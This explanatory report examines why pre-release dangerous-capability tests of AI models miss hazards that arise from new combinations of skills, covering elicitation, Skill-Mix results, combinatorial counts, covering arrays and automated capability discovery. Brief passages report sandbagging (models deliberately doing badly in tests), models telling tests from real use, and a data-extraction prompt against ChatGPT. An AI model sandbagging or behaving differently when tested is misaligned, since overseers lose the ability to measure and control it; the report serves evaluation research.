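# Hazardous AI capabilities found after release through unanticipated combinations of skills

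## What counts as a skill, a capability and a test before release

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and software, reading pictures, and answering questions about law or chemistry. The model acquires these abilities in training, from very large amounts of data, rather than having each one programmed by its developer, so the developer has to test it to find out what it has learned. Before a release, the leading developers look in particular for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a beginner make a biological weapon. These tests miss some abilities, which come to light only later, when the model already has many users.

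Testers can miss a harmful ability before release partly because it can arise when somebody combines several ordinary abilities for the first time, and there are far more possible combinations than anyone could test. Loose vocabulary makes the problem harder to discuss. People often use "skill" and "capability" interchangeably, and they write "the model cannot do this" when they mean "the model did not do this when we tried".

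### Skills, capabilities and elicitation

Suppose someone no longer remembers where an old holiday photograph of a garden was taken, so they give it to a model and ask for the garden's name. The model reads the image and picks out a tree fern, some blue poppies and the corner of a curved glasshouse. It uses its knowledge of plants to infer that tree ferns and blue poppies grow together outdoors only where the climate is mild and wet. It then searches the web for gardens in such places with a glasshouse of that shape, and returns a name.

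In this report, a skill is a narrow thing that a model can do, like recognising a tree fern. A capability is the ability to complete a whole task, usually by using several skills together, such as identifying a garden from a photograph. A skill combination is the use of two or more skills in one task where the result needs all of them. If the photograph had shown a sign with the garden's name on it, reading the image would have been enough, and adding a web search would not have made it a combination. A tester who examined image reading, botany and web search separately would record three good scores but nothing about whether the model could identify a garden from a photograph.

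A capability is hazardous if someone, or the model itself, could cause serious harm by using it. Whether a model has a capability depends partly on how it is prompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Elicitation means finding the conditions in which the model performs best. For example, a model asked only "where is this?" about a photo may guess, but it may answer correctly if told to list every visible plant and then reason about the climate.

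The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from the major companies, lists such techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can give the model tools, prompt it to split a task into parts, have it produce many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another. AISI cites research in which techniques of this kind improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task.

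Two elicitation terms come up often. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which it can try something, look at the result and try again. In the garden example, the scaffold is the software that passes the model's search terms to a search engine and returns the pages. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a token budget is the maximum amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, including any reasoning it writes before answering. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that testers set these caps to keep tests affordable and comparable. In doing so, testers assume that a larger budget would not change the result much. But in the garden example, a model that has to stop after three web pages may never reach the page with the right glasshouse.

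Propensity is how likely a model is to use a capability it has. A developer might train the model to decline when a photograph shows somebody's private garden. The model would then have a low propensity to name private gardens, but its capability would be unchanged, and a user with a clever enough prompt might still draw it out. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its whole testing scheme on this separation, with one set of tests for what a model could do and another for whether it tends to use its capabilities to do harm. A tester needs both, because knowing that a model can complete a task is little help in predicting when it would attempt the task unprompted, and its refusals are no evidence of what it could do.

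### How testers look for a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test, usually before release, of whether a model has a specified hazardous capability. Testers begin with a threat. For example, suppose they worry that thieves of rare plants might use a model to learn from a stranger's photograph where a valuable specimen grows. The testers work out who the thieves would be, what they would already know, and at which step a model would help them. This is called threat modelling, and good tests need an enormous amount of it, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to safety.

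The testers then build tasks. For the plant thief, they might collect 200 photographs of gardens whose names they know. For more serious threats, they can seldom test the real thing and have to use a substitute. In an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, testers cannot run an experiment to see whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can test whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. For hacking, testers often use capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained exercises in which the model must retrieve a string of characters hidden in a target computer.

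Next, the testers try to elicit the capability, with as much effort as the threat warrants. If they are worried about a novice thief, they should use prompts that a novice would write, and if they are worried about a well-funded gang, they should build the scaffold that such a gang would build. Finally, they compare the result with a threshold, preferably one they set beforehand, such as giving the correct name for half of the photographs. A model above the threshold needs safeguards or a delayed release.

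Time limits how much testing can be done before release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, a standard round of one to two weeks with manual elicitation, and an intensive round of several weeks that can include trials with human participants. A worrying or surprising result in a lower tier triggers testing in a higher one. A false all-clear in a lower tier can therefore prevent the testing that would have corrected it, and AISI lists as an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from a higher one.

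The more basic weakness is that the tests cover named capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine kinds of dangerous capability, including hacking, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition and long-range planning. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these, and noted that a user, a hired worker or another AI system could supply one that the model lacks. They left generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, off the list, while granting that these may be relevant too. This is a sensible way to keep the list short, but it leaves out the ordinary skills from which an unexpected combination would come.

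### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

A model has a capability if it can complete the task under at least one combination of prompt, scaffold, tools, fine-tuning and token budget that someone could use. One genuine success is therefore enough to show that the model has the capability. A hundred failures rule out only the hundred combinations tested, and the model might still succeed under another. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but no failure sets an upper bound.

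A success on a test establishes a lower bound on capability only if it was neither a lucky guess nor recalled from memory. If the test photographs were on the web with captions, the model may have seen them in training, which is a common defect of published tests. The lower bound also applies only to the task tested. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of hacking questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set. Its success rate against a real computer network could differ, because the problems there are not drawn from that set.

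A low score may mean that the model could not solve the problem, or only that it ran out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token budgets than usual on several hard tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, they allowed up to 5 million tokens per attempt, while published tests typically allow about 64,000. Scores on that exam and on a set of very hard mathematics problems kept rising well past the usual limits, though the extra budget helped less on other tests. McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual practice to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI, argues that a claim about capability that omits how the testers elicited it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

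Barnett and Thiergart hold that no amount of further testing of the present kind can establish an upper bound, and as a point of logic that seems right. But a developer worried about misuse needs to know only what attackers could get out of the model, not a bound over all of *E*. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers' failures to elicit a capability can be informative about this if the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers are. Testers may have real advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, but these largely disappear once anyone can download the model or if someone steals it. They also do not help against a model that acts on its own and uses abilities its testers never managed to bring out, or one that deliberately does badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

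Although a model's failure on a test cannot prove that it lacks an ability, assuming that it has every untested ability is also a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, states that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. Most untried combinations of skills are presumably useless or dull.

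### Three ways an ability can surface after release

Shevlane and colleagues gave two reasons to keep testing a model after its release. Users may find new applications or new ways of prompting, and the developer may update the model or connect it to new tools. The first reason combines two different kinds of discovery, a new application and a better prompt, and it helps to separate them.

- A new combination of skills. The testers had examined image reading, botany and web search, and it had occurred to nobody to ask for the name of a garden. A user asks, and it works. Neither the model nor its tools have changed.
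- Better elicitation of a known ability. Naming gardens was on the testers' list, and the model managed it for one photograph in twenty. A year later somebody writes a better scaffold, or simply allows a larger token budget, and the same model manages it for fifteen in twenty.
- A change to the model or its tools. The model had no access to the web when the testers examined it. The developer adds a search tool, and the model can now finish a task that it could not have finished before.

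Keeping these cases apart matters because each needs a different remedy. To catch a new combination, testers would have needed to think of the task. If elicitation was poor, they had thought of the task but needed to put more effort into it. If the tools changed after testing, the old result may have been correct for the system they tested, so they need to test again.

These categories overlap, and a real case can belong to two of them at once. A scaffold usually brings tools, for example, but AISI treats a new agent framework from an outside group as a development that lets users elicit more, and a newly connected web search as a change to the system. A workable rule is to classify a case as elicitation if the task was already on the list and outsiders only helped the model do it, and as change if the task depends on a tool or training that the tested version lacked. The later cases, from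 GPT-3 onwards, are easiest to compare when sorted this way.

### Capability overhang and the evaluation gap

"Capability overhang" is the usual name for undiscovered ability in a released model. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, gave an early statement of the idea in issue 321 of the weekly AI newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2023). He was writing in March 2023, the week after OpenAI announced GPT-4, which was more capable than its predecessors, could take images as input and could handle much longer texts. Clark concluded from these advances that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the
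 true extent of what the model could do, and that people would find out over the coming months and years through "a process of collective discovery". He added that "we don't know the full extent of plausible misuses or harms" either, as a consequence.

Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane and colleagues including Clark, listed capability overhang among the limitations of testing. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed how much this improved its performance.

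OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the phrase differently, to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. As evidence, OpenAI reports that a typical "power user" of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computation as a typical user. This gap in adoption can be wide even when everyone knows what the models can do. If newspapers had reported that a model could name gardens but few people tried it, there would be an overhang in OpenAI's sense but not in Clark's. Clark's sense is the one used below, because only it bears directly on hazards that testers missed, though the current size of that overhang is hard to determine.

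Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world. Much of their evidence is about tests that overstate a model's usefulness. In one study, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In other cases, tests miss a danger. Researchers who fine-tuned language models to sound warm found that the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

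Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap partly to tests that do not measure what they are supposed to, as when a model finds a shortcut through a multiple-choice test, and partly to the difference between tests and real deployment. Another reason they give, which better tests would not remove, is that people use general-purpose models in so many ways that nobody can design tests for everything that might go wrong. They add that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected even when testers look for it.

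## How fast the number of skill combinations grows

Suppose testers could write down 1,000 skills that a model has, each as narrow as recognising a tree fern. Checking every skill alone would take 1,000 tests. To count the pairs, they would choose one skill in 1,000 ways and another in 999, and halve the product, because botany with web search is the same pair as web search with botany. That makes 499,500 pairs. In general, the number of ways to choose k skills from a list of N is

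C(N, k) = N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1) / k!

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. When N is much larger than k, this is close to N^k / k!. With 1,000 skills, each extra skill in the set multiplies the count by roughly 200 to 330 over the range below.

| Skills used together | Sets available from 1,000 skills | Time to test all, at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 6 days |
| 3 | about 166 million | 5 years |
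| 4 | about 41 billion | 1,300 years |
| 5 | about 8.25 trillion | 260,000 years |

The one-second test is only a unit of measurement. A serious attempt at a hacking exercise can take a model hours, but testers can run many attempts at the same time. A developer that ran a million one-second tests at once could test every set of five skills in about 95 days, but at one US cent per test this would cost more than $82 billion. AISI's standard round can last two weeks, which at one test per second is enough time to cover every pair of skills but less than 1% of the triples.

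These figures leave out the order in which skills are used, the tools available and the context. Five skills can follow one another in 120 orders, and the order can matter, since a model that searches the web before it has looked closely at the plants will search for the wrong thing. An agent with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible sets of tools. If testers tried every order and every set of tools in 100 contexts, such as different languages or kinds of user, the 8.25 trillion sets of five skills would become about 10^20 distinct tests. That is more than testers would need to run, because many of the differences between tests would not affect the result. If an update gives the model one new skill, that skill forms 1,000 new pairs with the old ones and 41 billion new sets of five.

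### Skill-Mix, a test made of random combinations

The number of possible skill combinations matters much less if models can only repeat combinations that appeared in their training text. That text contains many combinations, but far fewer than are possible. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that bears on whether models are limited in this way.

The researchers collected 101 language skills and 100 topics. The skills include metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the issue) and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). Each skill has an entry or listing on Wikipedia, so it almost certainly appears in the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia. The topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping, are fairly rare in ordinary text. For each test, the researchers draw k skills and one topic at random, then ask the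 model to write at most k − 1 sentences on that topic using all k skills. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, and the model gets one chance to improve its first answer.

In one test, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using four skills: metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group to one member). It wrote as a duellist who calls the fight a dance with steel and says victory is as certain as an object falling. The duellist claims to be nimble because most duellists of such renown are, and says only an uneven battlefield could bring defeat. The answer ran to four sentences instead of three, which GPT-4 corrected on a second look. The researchers needed more than seven minutes for each of the four-skill questions they tried themselves.

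A second model grades the answer. It gives one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length, so full marks are k + 3. The model under test writes three answers for each combination. The grader marks each answer three times, and a majority vote decides each point. The combination counts as a success if any of the three answers earns full marks. The scores below are success rates over 100 combinations for each k, with GPT-4 as grader. The harsher version leaves out 17 skills that are common in web text and gives no credit for a skill if the answer mentions its name.

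| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, harsher version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |

The absolute scores depend heavily on the grader. At k = 5, GPT-4 scored 36% when GPT-4 did the grading and 63% when LLaMA-2-70B graded 30 combinations. Human graders were not clearly better. In a small trial, five language researchers disagreed with one another about as much as their average differed from GPT-4's marks. With both model graders, scores generally fall as k increases, and GPT-4 outscores the other models at larger k.

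These scores are from 2023 and don't measure current models. Later runs have mostly used smaller models or stopped at fewer skills. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports runs of DBRX, a model with 132 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at up to four skills. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) used the ten skills that Yu and colleagues made public to test a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. The experimenters taught it two logical skills separately, each through its own newly learned token, and never showed it an example that needed both. The model could then use the two together with high accuracy. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), from the vendor Arize, provides indirect evidence about newer models. It reports a re-run of a test of how many instructions a model can follow at once, which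 found about a tenfold gain in a year. Following many separate instructions is not the same as combining skills, but Skill-Mix does require a model to keep track of several demands at once.

In the most informative follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small models on about 14,000 texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The multi-skill texts used only literary and rhetorical skills, while the main test required combinations of other kinds, such as logic and everyday physics. At k = 3, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's score rose from 4% to 37%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 8% to 49%. Mistral's score also rose from 1% to 26% at k = 4, although no training text had combined more than three skills. The LLaMA models showed the same trend when Claude 3 Opus was the grader, so the gains were not just due to GPT-4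 favouring text that resembled its own.

Anyone who can fine-tune a released model may therefore be able to increase the range of skill combinations it can handle, at modest cost and without knowing in advance which combinations they want. Zhao and colleagues caution that the skills they held out of training were still closely related to the ones they trained on.

In one of their control experiments, training LLaMA on single-skill texts alone raised its score on single skills from 52% to 87%, but its score on pairs of literary and rhetorical skills went from 17% to 15%. The same training raised Mistral's score on pairs from 18% to 43%. A tester who saw only the improved single-skill scores could not have predicted either result.

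### Whether the combinations were in the training text

GPT-4's successes would be weak evidence that it can combine skills in new ways if it had read similar passages in training. OpenAI has not published the training text, so Yu and colleagues could not check for such passages, but they could estimate how many combinations a text of that size would contain.

Let p_s be the average share of short passages that show a given skill, p_t the average share that concern a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the training text, which stands in for the number of short passages. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, a passage shows k particular skills on a particular topic with probability p_s^k × p_t. The training text then holds about p_s^k × p_t × L passages for each combination. When that number is below 1, it is also the largest share of all combinations that the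 text could cover, because at best every passage covers a different one. Now suppose the model succeeds on a share α_k of all combinations. More than a third of its successes must be absent from the training text if

α_k > 1.5 × p_s^k × p_t × L

since the text could then account for fewer than two-thirds of them.

Yu and colleagues used RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, as a substitute for GPT-4's training text. They had GPT-4 label thousands of three-sentence samples, which gave upper estimates of 0.0144 for p_s, 0.0022 for p_t and 5 × 10^10 for L. The resulting threshold is about 7 at k = 4, 0.10 at k = 5 and 0.0015 at k = 6. No success rate can reach 7, so the method cannot be used for four skills. On the harsher version, GPT-4's success rates were 0.12 at k = 5 and 0.08 at k = 6, both above their thresholds.

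The result for five skills is fragile. A rate of 12% from 100 trials has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the rate is only 2 points above the threshold. The threshold also grows in proportion to the training text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 2 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for LLaMA-2, could cover 11% of the five-skill combinations, and they note that GPT-4 may have had more. Almost none of the successes would then be guaranteed to be new combinations. Small errors in p_s matter too, because the formula raises it to the fifth power. If the true value were 20% higher, the threshold would be about 25%. An error of that size is conceivable because the samples had three sentences and a five-skill answer may have four.

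The margin is much wider at six skills, where GPT-4's 8% is over 50 times the threshold. The training text would need about 65 trillion tokens for the threshold to reach 8%. With the same 20% error in p_s, the threshold would still be below 0.5%.

The assumption that skills occur independently is harder to judge. Yu and colleagues verified it for pairs of skills but not for larger sets, where checking takes far more work. It is surely false in places, since a handbook of rhetoric may describe metaphor, red herring and straw man within a page. But handbooks also tend to repeat the same groupings, and the bound counts every matching passage as a new combination, which overstates how many combinations the text covers. To overturn the six-skill result, clustering would have to make the training text cover about 50 times as many combinations as independence implies. That seems unlikely for skills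 and topics drawn at random, though nobody has ruled it out.

If the six-skill result stands, GPT-4's 8% score represents a very large number of combinations. The 84 skills left in the harsher version, with 100 topics, allow about 40 billion different six-skill tests. Eight per cent of those is more than 3 billion, and on the same assumptions nearly 99% of them were absent from the training text, meaning that nobody had put those skills together on that topic in a short passage. This does not mean that GPT-4 had an original idea about the topic, but it does mean that listing the combinations in the training text would not show what the model can do.

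### Why larger models should combine more skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) propose an explanation of how a model could become competent at skill combinations that were not in its training data. Their theory predates Skill-Mix and partly inspired it.

Arora and Goyal start with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Some loss is unavoidable, because a human writer could have continued in several ways. The rest, the excess loss, reflects what the model has not understood. Their example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that cannot tell will spread its probability too widely, both when answering a direct question about the sentence and, probably, when predicting the words that follow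 it. Arora and Goyal assume that errors on such questions closely track excess loss.

The theory represents language as a network with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires the skill. For example, to understand the councilmen sentence, a reader must be able to resolve pronouns, understand "because", and know something about permits and demonstrations. The theory assumes that each text requires k skills, drawn at random from the whole list.

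A model with a low average error could still be very bad at particular skills if its errors all fell on the texts that need them, and training may leave errors in any pattern. The random lines between texts and skills limit how many skills this can happen to. Each text connects to k skills scattered across the list, so no small set of texts can contain most of the texts for very many skills at once. Arora and Goyal prove an inequality that makes this exact. For instance, if each text needs 16 skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, then for at least 80% of skills, the mistakes affect no more than 25% of the texts that need the skill, whichever 10% of texts the mistakes fall on.

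The argument extends to combinations of skills by joining the texts at random into groups of k'. A group contains a mistake if any of its texts does, so the share of faulty groups is at most k' times the share of faulty texts. Each group draws on k × k' random skills, which can be treated as k random bundles of k' skills each, so the same inequality applies to bundles as to single skills. If the excess loss falls to 1/k' of its earlier value, the drop in errors cancels the increase from grouping, and the guarantee for bundles of k' skills is the same as the earlier one for single skills.

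The rate then follows from published measurements of how loss falls with scale. Making both a model and its training data ten times larger, which takes about a hundred times the computation, roughly halves the excess loss. So a model that is competent at single skills should be about as competent at pairs after one such scale-up, at sets of four after two, and at sets of eight after three. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills. Its successor, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would be proficient at most of the sets of eight. There are 10^32 ordered sets of eight, so its training data could have included only a tiny fraction of them.

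If this is right, the number of skill combinations to test grows much faster than the number of skills a model can combine. With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion possible sets of four and about 2.4 × 10^19 possible sets of eight. When a model moves from combining four skills to combining eight, the same number of tests would cover a share of the possible sets roughly 600 million times smaller.

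The evidence for the doubling is thin. Skill-Mix scores dropped off at two skills for the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, and at three for those with 13 and 70 billion. Larger models did better, as the theory predicts, but a tenfold increase in size did not double the number of skills. This was an imperfect test, because the theory requires training data to grow along with the model, and all three models had the same training data. The theory also covers only answering questions about text that resembles the training text, not writing new text or operating a computer, and it applies only to sets no larger than the number of skills in a single training text. Zhao and colleagues point out that their models got better at combining four and five skills after training on combinations of at most three, which the theory does not predict. Arora and Goyal describe their results as lower bounds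 and say actual gains could be faster.

### Unlisted skills and harmless combinations

The figure of 1,000 skills was invented, and there is no agreed figure. Arora and Goyal write that scholars have named thousands of language skills, and that models have undoubtedly learned many more that have no name. Yu and colleagues chose their 101 by hand, dropping some because they occur in almost any text and others because they combine badly. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) describes an automatic method that infers the skills behind 46,000 test questions from explanations that a model wrote for them. The method finds hundreds of groups of questions that share a skill, such as computing molar mass or applying constitutional law.

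The number of combinations depends heavily on the length of the skill list. A list of 100 broad skills gives 75 million sets of five, which a tester could work through in under two and a half years at one per second. A list of 10,000 narrow skills gives about 8 × 10^17, which would take longer than the age of the universe at the same rate. A developer could make exhaustive testing look feasible by choosing a short list, but each entry, such as "web search", would then cover many narrower abilities, and one test would only sample them. The lack of a definitive list therefore doesn't change the conclusion that nobody can test everything, but it does make any particular number of combinations, including 8.25 trillion, unreliable.

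A more serious weakness is that the count includes every set of skills, whether or not they are useful together. One of the 8.25 trillion sets consists of recognising tree ferns, rhyming in Portuguese, converting ounces to grams, spotting a straw man and sorting a spreadsheet. It is hard to think of any task that needs all five, let alone a dangerous one. Skill-Mix avoids this problem by inventing a task for every draw, which is nearly always possible when the task is to write a paragraph that shows five figures of speech. Harmful tasks such as carrying out a break-in or making a poison can't be invented to fit whichever skills are drawn.

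The number of hazardous combinations therefore depends on what fraction of all combinations are hazardous. If one in a billion sets of five skills were hazardous, there would be about 8,250 hazardous sets. At one in a trillion there would be about eight, and at one in 100 trillion there would probably be none. Nobody knows the fraction, and it can't be estimated from the number of combinations, so a large number of combinations does not by itself show that danger is likely.

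Nor does anyone search the combinations blindly. A thief who wants to find a rare plant will try the skills that might locate one and will ignore the rest, and testers who model the threat properly will do the same. That helps both sides, and it makes the raw count a poor guide to how long either would need. What testers cannot do is aim at a harm that has not occurred to them, and there the size of the untested remainder does count against them. (Whether a well-chosen sample could stand in for that remainder is a separate question.)

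This line of research is mostly about figures of speech and fallacies, and it offers little direct evidence linking the combination of skills to harm. Zhao and colleagues give two examples of requests that the original LLaMA-2-13B-Chat could not fulfil, and suggest that a model that gets better at combining skills "might also leave potential holes for AI safety". Two hand-picked examples from one small model show that the concern has some basis, but they can't be used to estimate how often such requests would succeed.

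## Whether a well-chosen sample of tests can stand in for all of them

Software engineers faced the problem of too many combinations long before AI developers did, and they found a partial solution. A device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible settings, has 10^20 combinations, while most budgets allow only a few hundred tests. Testing would be close to hopeless if every fault depended on the settings of all 20 inputs, but if every fault depended on only two, testers could just cover every pair of settings.

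### How few factors a software fault needs

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once before a fault appeared. For example, a fault that appears in a microwave oven only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes needs two conditions. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

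Faults in finished products were, if anything, easier to trigger than those in the NASA system, which was still in development. This suggests that the faults that reach users need not involve rare and intricate combinations.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the general pattern the "interaction rule" and recommends covering every combination of up to four to six factors, though it concedes that this cannot guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had not yet seen a fault that needed seven factors to trigger it. But only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to count the triggering conditions. Faults with complicated triggers are presumably harder to diagnose, so the other 233 recalls may have included faults that needed more conditions.

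The rule is useful because one test can exercise many combinations. Suppose a program must run on Windows or Linux, on an Intel or AMD processor, and with the older or newer internet protocol. There are eight configurations, but these four tests include every pair of settings:

| Test | System | Processor | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windows | Intel | older |
| 2 | Windows | AMD | newer |
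| 3 | Linux | Intel | newer |
| 4 | Linux | AMD | older |

A table of this kind is a covering array. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. For k on/off factors, Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum for pairs as the smallest n for which

C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. With 13 tests the left side is C(12, 7) = 792, which is too small for 1,000 factors. With 14 it is C(13, 7) = 1,716, so 14 tests are enough.

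Fourteen tests are enough to try every pair of factors in all four combinations of on and off. Every factor is off in the first test. Each factor is then on in seven of the other 13 tests, and no two factors have the same seven. For any two factors, there is therefore a test where only the first is on and another where only the second is on. There is also a test where both are on, because two sets of seven tests chosen from 13 must overlap. The first test covers the remaining combination, where both are off.

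Sets of five are nearly as manageable. There are about 264 trillion ways to choose five of 1,000 on-off factors and set them, but covering them all doesn't take trillions of tests, because each test covers 8.25 trillion. If a tester set every factor by coin toss in each of 1,100 tests, the expected number of missed settings would be about 0.18, and the chance of missing none would be more than 80%.

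### Why skills do not behave like switches

If this method worked for skills, the counting argument would fail. But the method relies on running a program with hundreds of factors on at once. In the 14-test array, each test after the first has an average of about 538 factors on. Many programs can run with 538 options enabled. However, if a model's success rate falls as skills are added, as GPT-4's did on Skill-Mix, to 29% at six skills, the model would fail a task that needed 538. Testers could learn nothing about any particular pair from that failure, because any of the 538 skills, or the length of the task, could have caused it.

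The two kinds of test also differ in which result is reassuring. In software testing it is a pass, and a single pass shows that none of the 499,500 pairs of settings in that run caused a fault. In a dangerous-capability evaluation it is a failure, but when a model fails an overloaded task, that doesn't rule out any of the combinations of skills the task involves. A success would provide evidence about many skills at once, but models are least likely to succeed on overloaded tasks.

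Tasks that use fewer skills avoid the overload but lose most of the saving. Suppose a model could reliably combine eight skills. A task that used all eight would exercise 28 pairs, so testers would need at least 17,840 tasks to cover every pair of 1,000 skills, compared with 14 tests for 1,000 switches. To cover every set of five skills, they would need at least 147 billion tasks.

Testers cannot turn off a model's knowledge of botany while it searches the web, and a task meant to need botany may not, as when the garden photograph includes a sign with the name on it. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as AI agents do. The six-factor limit has no obvious equivalent for skills. It came from reports of software failures, where the factors were settings that engineers had already defined. The number of skills behind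 a hazardous capability depends on how they are counted, for example whether "web search" is one skill or ten.

Covering arrays suit the parts of a model's setup that are either on or off. For an agent with ten optional tools, the formula gives six runs to cover every on/off combination of any two tools, and Lawrence and colleagues list 12 as the minimum for any three. A tester could also enable all ten, but if one tool distracts the model, the test might miss what the model could do without that tool.

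### Starting from the harm

Threat modelling narrows the set of skill combinations to test, because testers start with a harm and work back to the skills it needs. A rare-plant thief, for example, has to find where a valuable specimen grows, learn when the garden is empty, dig the plant up without killing it, and sell it. Testers can try the model on individual steps and, if it is safe, on the whole sequence.

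In an invented example, a theft takes four steps and each step can be done in three ways, which gives 81 routes. Fifty harms with the same structure would have about 4,000 routes in total. The method is practical because the workload depends on how many harms and routes testers can list, so adding a thousand irrelevant skills to the model would not increase it.

The method also makes failures more useful. If all 81 routes require the thief to find the garden, and the model cannot do that even after serious elicitation, then the model does not make any of those routes possible for a thief who cannot find it another way. This is about as close as capability testing comes to a passed software test that clears thousands of pairs. But ruling out the routes also depends on the thief having no other way to find the garden, and that assumption can easily be wrong, since a former gardener might sell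 the address.

This method misses harms that nobody imagined, and also familiar harms reached by routes that nobody imagined. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of the weaknesses of AI tests. One weakness it lists is that test makers can only write tests within the limits of their own knowledge. One of its examples is from 2023, when researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever and it produced several megabytes of sensitive training data. Testers could easily have listed leaked data as a harm, but few would have arrived at that command by working backwards from it.

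For a developer who has a few weeks and is worried about a specific harm, choosing tests by working backward from that harm still seems the best use of the time. This approach gives much weaker grounds for confidence about other risks.

### Searching without a list of harms

One way to cover the rest is to have a model invent the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one model as the "scientist" and another as the subject. In each round, the scientist is given a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It discards any family too similar to existing tasks. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, and the program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

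With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each, ranging from code and puzzles to legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that Lu and colleagues could not find online, but it failed at some very simple combinations. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but not the third.

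At ten cents per task, testing every pair of 1,000 skills once would cost about $50,000, every triple about $17 million, and every set of four more than $4 billion. A large developer could afford to test the pairs and triples, although a single ten-cent task is a poor attempt to elicit a capability. For small combinations, price is therefore less of an obstacle than knowing what the search has left out.

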